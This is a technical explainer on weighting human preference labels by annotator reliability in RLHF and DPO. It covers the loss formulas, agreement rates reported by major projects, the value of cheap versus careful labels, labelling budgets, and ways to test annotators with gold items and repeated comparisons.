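# Weighting Human Feedback by Annotator Quality in RLHF

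## How human labels train a model, and why the busiest annotators count most

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and records which is better. Developers collect many thousands of these preference labels and adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of response annotators choose.

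Annotators differ in how well they judge. Some nearly always agree with specialists, some guess, and some know one field well but little about others. Standard training ignores these differences and counts every label the same, which is called equal weighting. The alternative is to multiply each label by a reliability weight, which is larger for annotators whose judgement has proved good.

### From a label to a trained model

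RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Annotators then label comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, with one or more annotators per comparison. The developers use these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

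A formula from statistics connects scores to labels. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let the reward gap Δ be the score of the response that the annotator chose minus the score of the other one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that choice as

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap Δ of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(Δ) over all labels. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen response is already two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Each label moves the scores with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A mistaken label on a clear comparison therefore has about seven times the force of a correct one.

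Anthropic's researchers checked the formula against data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Accuracy on test comparisons followed σ(Δ) closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness, but the predictions of one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The curve predicts the choices of the crowd workers who supplied the labels, so if those workers share a mistake, a well-fitted reward model reproduces it.

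The final stage trains the language model to maximise the expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model (normally the model as it stood before this stage). This keeps the language model near the kind of text that annotators judged. Each annotator influences this stage only through the scores.

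Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, set out the derivation. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the trained model's probability for a response y to a prompt x is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, r is the score, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the Z term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is

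Δ = β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

The DPO loss is also −log σ(Δ), but the reward gap Δ now measures how much more the probability of the chosen response has risen during training than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Each label affects the language model directly, and a reliability weight can multiply the loss as it can for a reward model.

### Whose labels make up the loss

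Suppose annotator k supplied n_k of the N labels. The average loss over all labels equals the sum, over annotators, of (n_k/N) times the average loss on that annotator's own labels. When all labels are weighted equally, each annotator's weight in the loss is therefore their share of the labels, and someone who works twice as fast counts twice as much. Careless annotators may influence the model slightly more than their share, because labels that contradict the model's scores produce larger gradients.

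In a hypothetical example, one annotator supplies 900 labels and matches the expert consensus (the label qualified judges agree on) 63% of the time, while another supplies 100 and matches it 85% of the time. Together, their labels match it 65% of the time. If they had swapped workloads, the figure would be 83%.

Real projects have been about this lopsided. Anthropic's 2022 dataset held roughly 160,000 comparisons, and the team treated them all as "binary and of equal weight". About 20 crowd workers produced some 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The researchers vetted those workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter on label quality.

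The way workers were paid also affected how much data they supplied. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks paid by the piece, produced data much faster than freelancers on Upwork, whom the team could easily pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the datasets, although the researchers found very high-quality conversations easier to encourage on Upwork. Under equal weighting, the faster workers had more influence on the reward model because they supplied more of its data.

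In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarising Reddit posts, OpenAI's researchers instead paid annotators by the hour, not per comparison, and kept those who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers. They still collected only one label for most comparisons, to maximise the number of labels produced per hour or per dollar.

### Weighting annotators, comparisons or single labels

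With a weight w, the loss on a label becomes −w log σ(Δ). Methods differ in what w depends on.

A label's weight can depend on the annotator, in which case all of that person's labels get the same weight. This requires a record of who gave each label, and it ignores differences among one person's labels. A careful annotator's misclick keeps its full weight, and so does a programmer's opinion on a medical question.

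A comparison's weight in training can depend on how much its annotators agree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote normally produce the same training example. Their method lowers the weight as the vote becomes more divided, and gives reliable annotators' votes more influence when measuring that division. It is of little use for a dataset with only one label per comparison.

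The weight can also depend on the individual label. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct from the annotator's reliability and the label's plausibility under the model being trained. This can catch a misclick, and it needs only one label per comparison. Its weakness is that it checks labels against the same model they are used to train. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that if the model starts out badly misaligned, the method may assign high confidence to wrong labels.

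If two annotators with good records choose response A and two with poor records choose response B, weighting by annotator tilts the result towards A. Weighting by agreement reduces the influence of the whole comparison, because the vote is split. If the model also scores A higher, weighting by label keeps most of the influence of the votes for A and removes most of the influence of the votes for B.

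### How often annotators agreed

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes OpenAI's first project of this kind on language models, warned that its comparisons had no "unambiguous ground truth", especially where the two outputs were similar. Later projects quantified the problem. Those usually cited are the summarisation work, Anthropic's assistant, InstructGPT and *Safe RLHF* (2023). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, and *Safe RLHF* collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety.

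| Year | Project | Annotators with researchers | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 77% ± 2 | 72% |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | – | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | about 63% | – |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | – | 61.65% on one overall preference; 69.00% on helpfulness; 66.53% on safety |

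Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and full agreement scores 1, Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26 and OpenAI's 77% becomes 0.54.

That gap may reflect how the workers were selected and what they judged, as well as how good they were. OpenAI selected annotators for agreement with its researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the InstructGPT screening did too. Anthropic did not, and its workers judged open-ended conversation on any topic, not summaries. The Anthropic team also thought its workers' quality had probably improved during the project.

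The 77% agreement rate does not mean that 23% of the labels were wrong. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (± 4) on the same set of summaries. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversights and unsettled criteria, though people who discuss a question also tend to converge for social reasons. The wording of the question also affects agreement. The crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often about helpfulness alone than about which response was better overall.

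In early work, the summarisation team found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. These results are evidence against the simplest remedy, discarding weak labels, but they do not show whether giving those labels less weight would help.

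The large developers have published few other figures. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how the field treats disagreement between annotators, cites an analysis finding that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Newer figures come from outside those developers' projects and measure slightly different things. Huang and colleagues estimate a mean reliability of 0.646 for the annotators of MultiPref, a public dataset. This is close to Anthropic's 63% but measured differently. MultiPref's labels include ties, so guessing would score 33%, and annotators are compared against a "true" preference inferred from their own votes, which probably raises the estimate.

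In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 assistant responses, and each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Individual annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM, another feedback dataset, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Some of those differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but inconsistency this widespread is not caused by a few bad annotators.

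### MultiPref, and the benchmarks

Researchers who study weighting need to know who gave each label, but few public datasets record this. The main one that does is MultiPref, which Lester James Miranda and colleagues released in 2024. It has 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison. The pool had 227 annotators, none of whom belonged to both groups. They gave 41,844 labels in total, an average of about 184 each. Ferrara and colleagues count 26% of the labels as ties, which leaves 30,847 that favour one response.

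Annotators also recorded how strong their preference was, how confident they felt, and which response was more helpful, truthful and harmless. They gave 69% of the labels the highest of four confidence levels and another 27% the second highest. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, "expert" here refers to a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Whether people with such degrees judge chatbot answers better has to be measured.

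Researchers usually judge a weighting method by the model that comes out at the end, on three scores:

- The AlpacaEval 2 win rate is the rate at which an automatic judge, itself a language model, favours the model's answers over those of a fixed GPT-4 version (gpt-4-1106-preview) on 805 open-ended prompts.
- The length-controlled win rate adjusts that figure for answer length, because a judge may favour an answer merely for being longer.
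- Arena-Hard is a win rate against an older GPT-4 version (gpt-4-0314) on 500 difficult queries from real users.

The opponents are old models, so these scores are useful for comparing training methods on one small model but are a poor guide to how it ranks today. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on MultiPref with ordinary DPO, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 31.6% to 39.5%, its length-controlled rate from 30.3% to 35.6%, and its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 43.7%. Cao and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO with that model and dataset and got an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 39.3% and a length-controlled rate of 36.7%. A one-point difference between papers should therefore carry little weight.

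### The assumption of one true preference

Reliability is the probability that an annotator's label matches the true preference, so most weighting methods have to assume that each comparison has a true preference. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Cao and colleagues posit a "noise-free preference", the label annotators would give if they made no errors. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard RLHF similarly treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, which means the noise averages out with enough labels.

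Huang and colleagues use "true preference" to mean a statistical summary of differing judgements and do not claim that one answer is objectively correct, though the arithmetic is the same under either meaning. When one of their example questions asked what a Sierpinski triangle is, all four annotators chose the same explanation. They disagreed on another that asked for good ways to keep food warm. Two careful people may differ for good reasons on a question like that, and a method that assumes a single true preference will rate one of them as less reliable.

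## Choosing between more labels and more accurate labels

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can buy many cheap labels or fewer careful ones, and can spread them over many comparisons or collect several for each. The choice depends mainly on how fast a label loses value as annotators make more mistakes, and its value falls faster than annotator accuracy does.

### What one label is worth

An annotator who is right with probability p is as accurate as someone who knows the true preference on a fraction 2p − 1 of comparisons and guesses at random on the rest. An annotator who is right 70% of the time therefore matches someone who knows the true preference on 40% of comparisons and guesses on the other 60%, getting half of those right. For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, the known fraction is 80%.

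Let Δ now be the score of response A minus the score of response B. An annotator who made no mistakes would choose A with probability σ(Δ). One who is right with probability p chooses A with probability

q = p·σ(Δ) + (1 − p)·(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·σ(Δ)

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. If one kind of label carries twice the information of another, half as many labels give the same precision. For a choice between two options, the information equals the squared slope of q with respect to Δ, divided by q(1 − q):

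I = (2p − 1)² · [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))]² / [q(1 − q)]

When the two responses are about equally good, Δ is near 0, both σ(Δ) and q are near 1/2, and the expression reduces to (2p − 1)²/4. It equals 1/4 for a perfect annotator, so a label from an annotator with accuracy p is worth (2p − 1)² times as much as a perfect one. That is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.16 at 70%. One label from a 90% annotator gives the reward model as much information as four from 70% annotators, so a buyer can pay up to four times as much for it.

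When A is clearly better, q approaches p, and the denominator becomes p(1 − p). Apart from a factor that is the same for every annotator, a label's value is then

(2p − 1)² / (4p(1 − p))

This equals 1.78 at 90% accuracy and 0.19 at 70%, a ratio of about nine. It is also the right measure when several people vote on a comparison that has a definite answer. Direct calculation confirms this, since a majority of nine 70% annotators is right 90.1% of the time, almost the same as one 90% annotator. The advantage of more accurate annotators shrinks for higher accuracy targets. Reaching 97% by majority vote takes three annotators at 90% or 21 at 70%, a ratio of seven.

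The ratio of four applies to reward-model training on close comparisons, where even annotators who made no mistakes would disagree. The ratio of nine applies to votes on questions such as whether a program runs or a date is correct. The ratio rises gradually between these extremes and is 5.8 at a reward gap of 2. Both formulas assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If they all favour longer answers, extra votes repeat the same mistake.

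### Spending $50,000

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the few available prices for human labels. The team at Skywork AI, which builds open reward models, estimated that each human-labelled comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. They also planned a hypothetical budget of $50,000, at $0.50 per human label.

Suppose $50,000 can buy either $0.10 labels from annotators who are 70% accurate or $0.70 labels from annotators who are 90% accurate. These pairings of price and accuracy are invented. Skywork used one group of fewer than 20 trained annotators, so its price range probably reflects the effort each comparison needed rather than separate rates for crowd workers and experts.

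| What $50,000 buys | 70% annotators at $0.10 | 90% annotators at $0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 500,000 | 71,400 |
| Value on close comparisons (in perfect labels) | 80,000 | 45,700 |
| Value as votes on clear-cut comparisons | 95,200 | 127,000 |
| Value on close comparisons that also cost $0.20 each to prepare | 26,700 | 35,600 |

The careful annotators cost seven times as much per label. On close comparisons their labels are worth only four times as much, so the price is too high, but it is fair on clear-cut ones. A small cost for preparing each comparison makes careful labels the better buy on close comparisons too, because the buyer pays that cost again for every cheap label on a new comparison. Preparation can be expensive when annotators write the prompts and hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's workers did.

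In Skywork's experiments, more accurate labels raised reward model scores more than extra labels did. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on a growing pool of public comparisons and averaged their benchmark scores. With the original labels, the average rose only from 70.0 to 72.2 over eight rounds of added data. It reached 79.0 when people and human-guided language models removed the comparisons whose labels looked wrong. Reversing those labels instead of discarding them raised it to 83.0. Filtering by language models without human guidance gave an average of 74.2. However, language models had supplied many of the original labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about labels from hurried crowd workers.

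### One label on many comparisons, or several on few

The question is older than language models. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied it when online marketplaces had just made cheap, error-prone labels available. They start from majority voting. If 2N + 1 labellers are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ (from i = 0 to N) C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1 − p)^i

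where i counts the wrong votes and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose who cast them. Three 70% labellers reach 78%.

By the measure for close comparisons, three labels that are each 70% accurate are worth 0.48 in total when spread over three comparisons, but 0.32 when combined by majority vote into one label that is 78% accurate. The vote loses a third of the value, mainly because the second and third labels on a comparison partly repeat the information in the first. Giving a 3–0 result more weight than a 2–1 result would raise the value only to 0.37. Spreading the labels out is therefore better if new comparisons are free. Three votes on one comparison are the better use of money once preparing a comparison costs about as much as labelling it once. If annotators are 90% accurate, preparation has to cost about four times as much as a label for this to hold.

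Sheng and colleagues tested this choice on 12 standard datasets by flipping correct labels at a set rate and training decision trees on the results. When a new example cost three times as much as a label and labellers were 60% accurate, buying five labels per example beat buying one on eleven datasets and tied on the twelfth. Even when new examples were free, relabelling was sometimes better. On a dataset of mushroom descriptions, relabelling 100 examples at 60% accuracy improved the model more than labelling new ones, but with 50 examples and 80% accuracy, labelling new ones was better. New examples lose their advantage once the model has seen enough of them. The arithmetic above leaves this out because it assumes every new comparison contributes as much as the last.

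Giving labellers equal votes also wastes the skill of the good ones. If three people are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so the buyer would get more accurate labels by asking only the best of them.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, made the strongest case for single labels. They proved an upper limit on a trained classifier's extra error, which for r labels per example and N labels in total is proportional to

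√r / [(1 − 2β)·√N]

Here β is the average probability still assigned to the wrong answer after r labels. Extra labels lower β but raise √r. For a single label, 1 − 2β equals (2p − 1)², which also appears in the value of a close comparison. When workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, one label per example gives the lowest limit.

Khetan and colleagues found that single labels gave the best results even at much lower accuracy. In one test with ten classes of image, they simulated workers, a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed, for an average accuracy of about 28%. They also got the best results from single labels on MS-COCO, a photograph collection with real crowd labels, when they fixed the total at 35,000 labels.

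Preference data are less likely to meet the proof's conditions. The agreement rates in RLHF projects suggest that many annotators are less than 82.5% accurate. The proof also requires that some available model can predict the true labels with at most 25% error, and preferences are harder to predict than the contents of a photograph.

The recent evidence on this choice comes from neighbouring problems:

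- *Building comparisons.* *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) covers data in which annotators pick the best of N responses. It recommends a larger N, and so more effort per comparison, when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons with a smaller N when automatic judges are cheap. It puts the cost of finding the best response at no more than log₂ N pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Eight responses need three rounds and seven comparisons, so the extra effort costs more than the paper implies.
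- *Search engines.* *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the number of relevance labels fixed. One relevant passage for every query produced better rankings than two for half the queries or four for a quarter. The extra labels were for different passages, so they could not correct a mistaken first label.
- *Evaluation.* *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more ratings per item were an efficient way to reach statistical significance. Evaluators need to know how far opinions vary on each item, while a reward model can average over many comparisons.

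Single labels have another drawback for anyone who plans to weight annotators. If no two annotators label the same example, their labels can't be compared. The usual way to estimate reliability without an answer key is expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability and inferring the true labels. With one label per example, the majority vote is the annotator's own label, so EM estimates that every annotator is perfect, as Khetan and colleagues point out. Their alternative compares each annotator's labels with the predictions of the model being trained, which works only if that model is reasonably accurate and each annotator has labelled many examples.

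A developer could collect second labels for a random tenth of the comparisons, but this would give only a rough estimate of how often each annotator agrees with others. An annotator with 184 labels, the MultiPref average, would have about 18 that overlap with someone else's. At 70% agreement, the standard error on 18 labels is 11 percentage points, against 3 points if all 184 overlapped. *ResponseRank* had the same problem when it kept one of MultiPref's four labels per comparison to imitate ordinary RLHF data. Drawing a smaller training set at random could have left some annotators with a single comparison, so *ResponseRank* added each annotator's comparisons as a block.

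### Speed, pay and checking

How long an annotator spends on a comparison depends partly on how the buyer pays. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time could work twice as fast at 70%. On close comparisons, each label's value would drop from 0.36 to 0.16. If the buyer pays per label, rushing doubles the annotator's hourly income, and the buyer gets less than half the value for the same money. If the buyer pays by the hour, the annotator gains nothing by rushing, and a rushed hour is worth only about a tenth less to the buyer, since two labels worth 0.16 replace one worth 0.36. This supports the decision by OpenAI's summarisation team to pay by the hour, although hourly pay gives annotators no reason to be careful either.

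Khetan and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that paying annotators per answer encourages them to favour speed over accuracy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that annotators will start labelling at random to save effort if nobody monitors them, even if they have no bad intentions. It models this behaviour mathematically and looks for payment schemes that would prevent it. Such schemes are difficult because honest annotators may disagree, and because the quality of the finished model is a late and noisy sign of how hard any one person worked. Developers can also mix in gold items, which are comparisons whose expert-consensus label they already know.

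The clearest measurement of careful work comes from Skywork. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points.
- When they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points.
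- Under the full protocol, the gain was 3.2 points. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model execute code, and they could consult AI assistants as long as they made the final judgement themselves.

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. The protocol gave annotators information and tools as well as requiring effort, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. Still, a tight time limit would rule out this kind of checking, since nobody can look up a fact and run a program in ten seconds. Spending money on checking may improve labels more than spending it on finding more talented annotators.

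### When an expert is worth the price

Under the value formula, an expert who costs k times as much as a crowd worker is worth the price for close comparisons only if the expert's 2p − 1 is at least √k times as large. If the crowd worker is right 65% of the time, an expert at twice the price must be right 71% of the time, one at four times the price 80%, and one at nine times the price 95%. Above eleven times the price, even a perfect expert is not worth the price for close comparisons.

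MultiPref, with its expert and crowd labels, could show where real experts fall, but the obvious test would give a biased answer. According to *ResponseRank*, the dataset's official label is the majority vote of its annotations, so scoring annotators against that label compares them partly with themselves. A fairer test would score each group against labels from the other, or look at agreement within each group. If two annotators have the same reliability p and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², and it follows that

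(2p − 1)² = 2a − 1

Two annotators who agree on 70% of comparisons therefore supply labels worth 0.4 each, and two who agree on 60% supply labels worth 0.2 each. If experts agreed 70% of the time and crowd workers 60%, it would be reasonable to pay experts up to twice as much per label. The method overstates the value of annotators who share a bias, and experts with the same training may well share some. MultiPref also recorded how long each label took, so researchers could check whether experts judge better or only take more time.

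In some fields a developer can buy the correct outcome itself. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) sets the price of a preference label at 1 and the price of a true outcome together with a preference label at ρ, and looks for the best mix under the constraint

ρ·n_true + n_pref ≤ B

With a budget B of 1,000 and ρ = 5, the developer can buy 1,000 preference labels, 200 true outcomes with a preference label for each, or a mix of the two. Many chatbot prompts have no true outcome to buy, and for those the nearest substitute is an expert's opinion.

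### Choosing which comparisons people label

A developer can also save money by asking for more labels only where the first ones leave doubt. Sheng and colleagues found that the natural way to do this, relabelling the examples with the most divided votes, did worse in the long run than relabelling every example in turn. If labellers are right 60% of the time, the majority answer is practically certain after a vote of 600 to 400, but has only a 77% chance of being right after three unanimous votes. Because the rule looked only at how divided the votes were, new labels kept going to examples of the first kind and never to the second.

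They replaced it with an estimate of the probability that the current majority is wrong, given the number of votes on each side. When labellers were 60% accurate, this raised the average accuracy of the trained models across the 12 datasets from 73.7% to 76.4%. Choosing examples on which a set of trained models was unsure gave 78.8%, and combining both signals gave 79.5%. The simulated labellers all had the same error rate on every example, but Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to differ and to make correlated mistakes.

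With language models available as annotators, developers can let a model label most comparisons and route only the difficult ones to people. Miranda and colleagues, who released MultiPref, proposed combining human and AI labels in this way. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, extended the approach to users who want different things from an assistant. A small language model first predicts each user's preference. For every comparison, the method estimates how wrong that prediction is likely to be:

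s = μ(1 − p̂)² + (1 − μ)p̂²

Here p̂ is the small model's probability that the user prefers response A, and μ is the average probability given by three larger models. If the small model gives 0.9 and the larger ones average 0.2, s is 0.65. If all of them give 0.9, s is 0.09. If the small model is unsure and gives 0.5, s is 0.25 whatever the larger models give. People therefore label the comparisons on which the small model appears to be confidently wrong before those on which it is uncertain. The method also gives priority to users whose preferences the AI labels represent badly and, if the developer wishes, to a chosen group.

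Ding and colleagues used labels from users on 20% of the comparisons and recovered 75–86% of the difference in preference prediction between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on correct labels. But the users were synthetic and their "human" labels were taken without error from the dataset, so the experiment did not test the effect of annotator mistakes. This kind of routing also misses comparisons on which all the models make the same mistake, because nothing then marks the comparison as needing a person.

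### Letting a small model supply most of the labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, rely on human labels even less. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization, has three steps:

1. They train a weak language model, with between 125 million and 500 million parameters, as a reward model on a random part of the human-labelled comparisons.
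2. The weak model scores the responses in the remaining comparisons, and the response with the higher score becomes the chosen one.
3. They train a stronger model on these machine-labelled comparisons with DPO or a similar method, and multiply the loss on each comparison by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to its own choice.

A comparison has a weight near 0 if the weak model is undecided about it and near 1 if the model is certain. The weight depends on the model's confidence in each comparison, not on who supplied the original labels.

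On Anthropic's 2022 dataset, this procedure scored 70.3% with 20% of the human labels, against 69.7% for ordinary DPO with all of them. The score is how often a separate reward model rates the trained model's answer above that of the same kind of model before preference training. With 30% of the labels, the procedure scored higher than full human labelling in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, which used Anthropic's full dataset and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, full human labelling scored higher, at 71.9% to 69.9%.

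The 0.6-point lead is small, and Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost. Before preference training, they fine-tuned each strong model on the chosen responses, which came from people in one condition and from the weak model in the other. Their description suggests that they then compared each trained model with its own fine-tuned starting point. If so, a higher score may reflect a worse starting point rather than a better final model. For Anthropic's data, the scorer was one of Skywork's reward models, so no person confirmed that the answers had improved.

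The evidence for the weighting itself is firmer. It averaged 72.3% across six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 68.5% for training on only the most confident 30% of the weak model's labels. The reported lead over an earlier method with unweighted machine labels is harder to interpret, because the new method also trained a better weak model. On Anthropic's data, the new weak models matched human labels about 63–64% of the time, compared with about 52–53% for those trained the earlier way. Even with 63–64% agreement, such a model would be a poor check on individual annotators.

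*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found a more modest reduction in the human labels needed. It trained a small classifier (a probe) on 500 human labels and used it to label a much larger set. With DPO on Anthropic's data, the result matched direct training on between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so each human label was as useful as roughly two to five used directly. On two other datasets, the machine-labelled versions only occasionally beat the full original ones. The method is useful for a small project but far from a replacement for a large human dataset.

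## Measuring an annotator's accuracy, consistency and calibration

A reliability weight must be based on some measurement of the annotator. Developers can measure accuracy with gold items, consistency by asking the same question twice, and calibration by asking annotators how sure they are. These tests use labels that could have gone into training data, and a short test provides little information about one person.

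### Accuracy on gold items

To build a gold set, a developer draws comparisons at random from the labelling queue and has several experts label each one separately. The comparisons on which the experts agree become gold items. The developer mixes these, unmarked, into each annotator's work and counts how often the annotator's label matches the experts'.

Gold items should be drawn at random from the data, because hand-picked items tend to be cleaner or more obvious than the rest, and annotators may learn to recognise them. Even a randomly drawn gold set is easier than the data it comes from, because it excludes comparisons on which the experts disagreed. A score on gold items therefore tends to overstate an annotator's accuracy on the rest of the data.

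Experts should label answers before discussing them. Discussion settles most disagreements, as it did for OpenAI's summarisation researchers, but if it comes too early, the most persuasive person decides the answer. Clearer instructions also help. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, three annotators judged each long answer. After the team improved the instructions, all three agreed about correctness on 75% of answers, up from 61%. If the annotators were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each one's accuracy rose from about 85% to about 91%, and the error rate of their majority verdict fell from about 6% to about 2%.

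Mistakes in the gold labels make annotators look more alike than they are. If a share e of the gold labels is wrong, an annotator with accuracy p scores e + (1 − 2e)p on average. When 6% of the gold labels are wrong, a 90% annotator scores 85% and a 60% annotator scores 59%.

Raw agreement also flatters people who would often match the key without reading. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

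κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the annotator gave the same mix of labels at random. With two equally common answers c is 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.6.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the labels were "fully supported", so judges labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about three-quarters of the time. That leaves a κ of only 0.35 to 0.4.

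In preference data, the preferred response is often the longer one. If the longer response is correct on 70% of gold items, an annotator who always picks it scores 70% without reading anything. Their κ is 0 if the developer records labels as "longer" or "shorter", but 0.4 if the labels are "left" and "right" and positions are random. Balancing the gold set by length avoids this problem. Developers should also compare κ only between annotators who saw the same mix of items. An annotator who is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, gets a κ of 0.60 on a balanced set but 0.35 on a set where one label is correct for 90% of items.

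### How little a short test reveals

Suppose an annotator gets 16 of 20 gold items right. The 95% interval for their true accuracy is about 58% to 92%, which could describe either a poor annotator or an excellent one. With 80 of 100 right, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%, and with 320 of 400 right, to 76% to 84%.

Small tests are especially bad for ranking annotators. If one annotator's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 70%, the weaker one scores higher on a 20-item test 18% of the time and ties another 11% of the time. A developer could also promote or dismiss annotators because of luck. If 20 annotators each have a true accuracy of 75%, there is an 85% chance that at least one scores 90% or more on the same test and an 88% chance that at least one scores 60% or less.

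Longer tests are practical only for annotators who label a lot. Anthropic's main crowd workers averaged about 6,400 comparisons each, so 100 gold items would have made up under 2% of their work. The average MultiPref annotator gave 184 labels, and 100 gold items would have made up more than half of those. For people who label little, developers have to infer reliability from agreement with others or pull uncertain scores towards the average.

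### Repeating, rewording and swapping

A developer can test consistency without experts by showing annotators a comparison they have already labelled and checking whether they choose the same response again. The repeat can be identical, reworded without changing the meaning, or shown with the two responses in the opposite order.

Consistency is worth reporting separately for each type of repeat, because an annotator who always picks the response on the left is 100% consistent on identical repeats and 0% on repeats with the responses swapped, while one who guesses scores about 50% on both. Reworded items are harder to write because any change of meaning justifies a change of answer. Replacing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" is a fair test, but replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" adds a criterion.

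Consistency limits how accurate someone can be. If an annotator gives the same one of two answers on a share a of repeats, their accuracy on those items is at most

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

apart from sampling error. That is 95% for someone who repeats 90% of their answers and 80% for someone who repeats 68%. There is no matching lower limit, since a person can make the same mistake every time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These percentages imply groups of 46 and 29 comparisons, so the 15-point gap could be chance. The researchers tested models only on the stronger preferences.

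Repeating an item too soon tests an annotator's memory instead of their judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), whose *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* is the fullest treatment of consistency in human feedback, recommend showing at least 20 other items before the repeat, and preferably saving it for a separate session. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. In their costing, five annotators each label 2,000 items and repeat 100 of them, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

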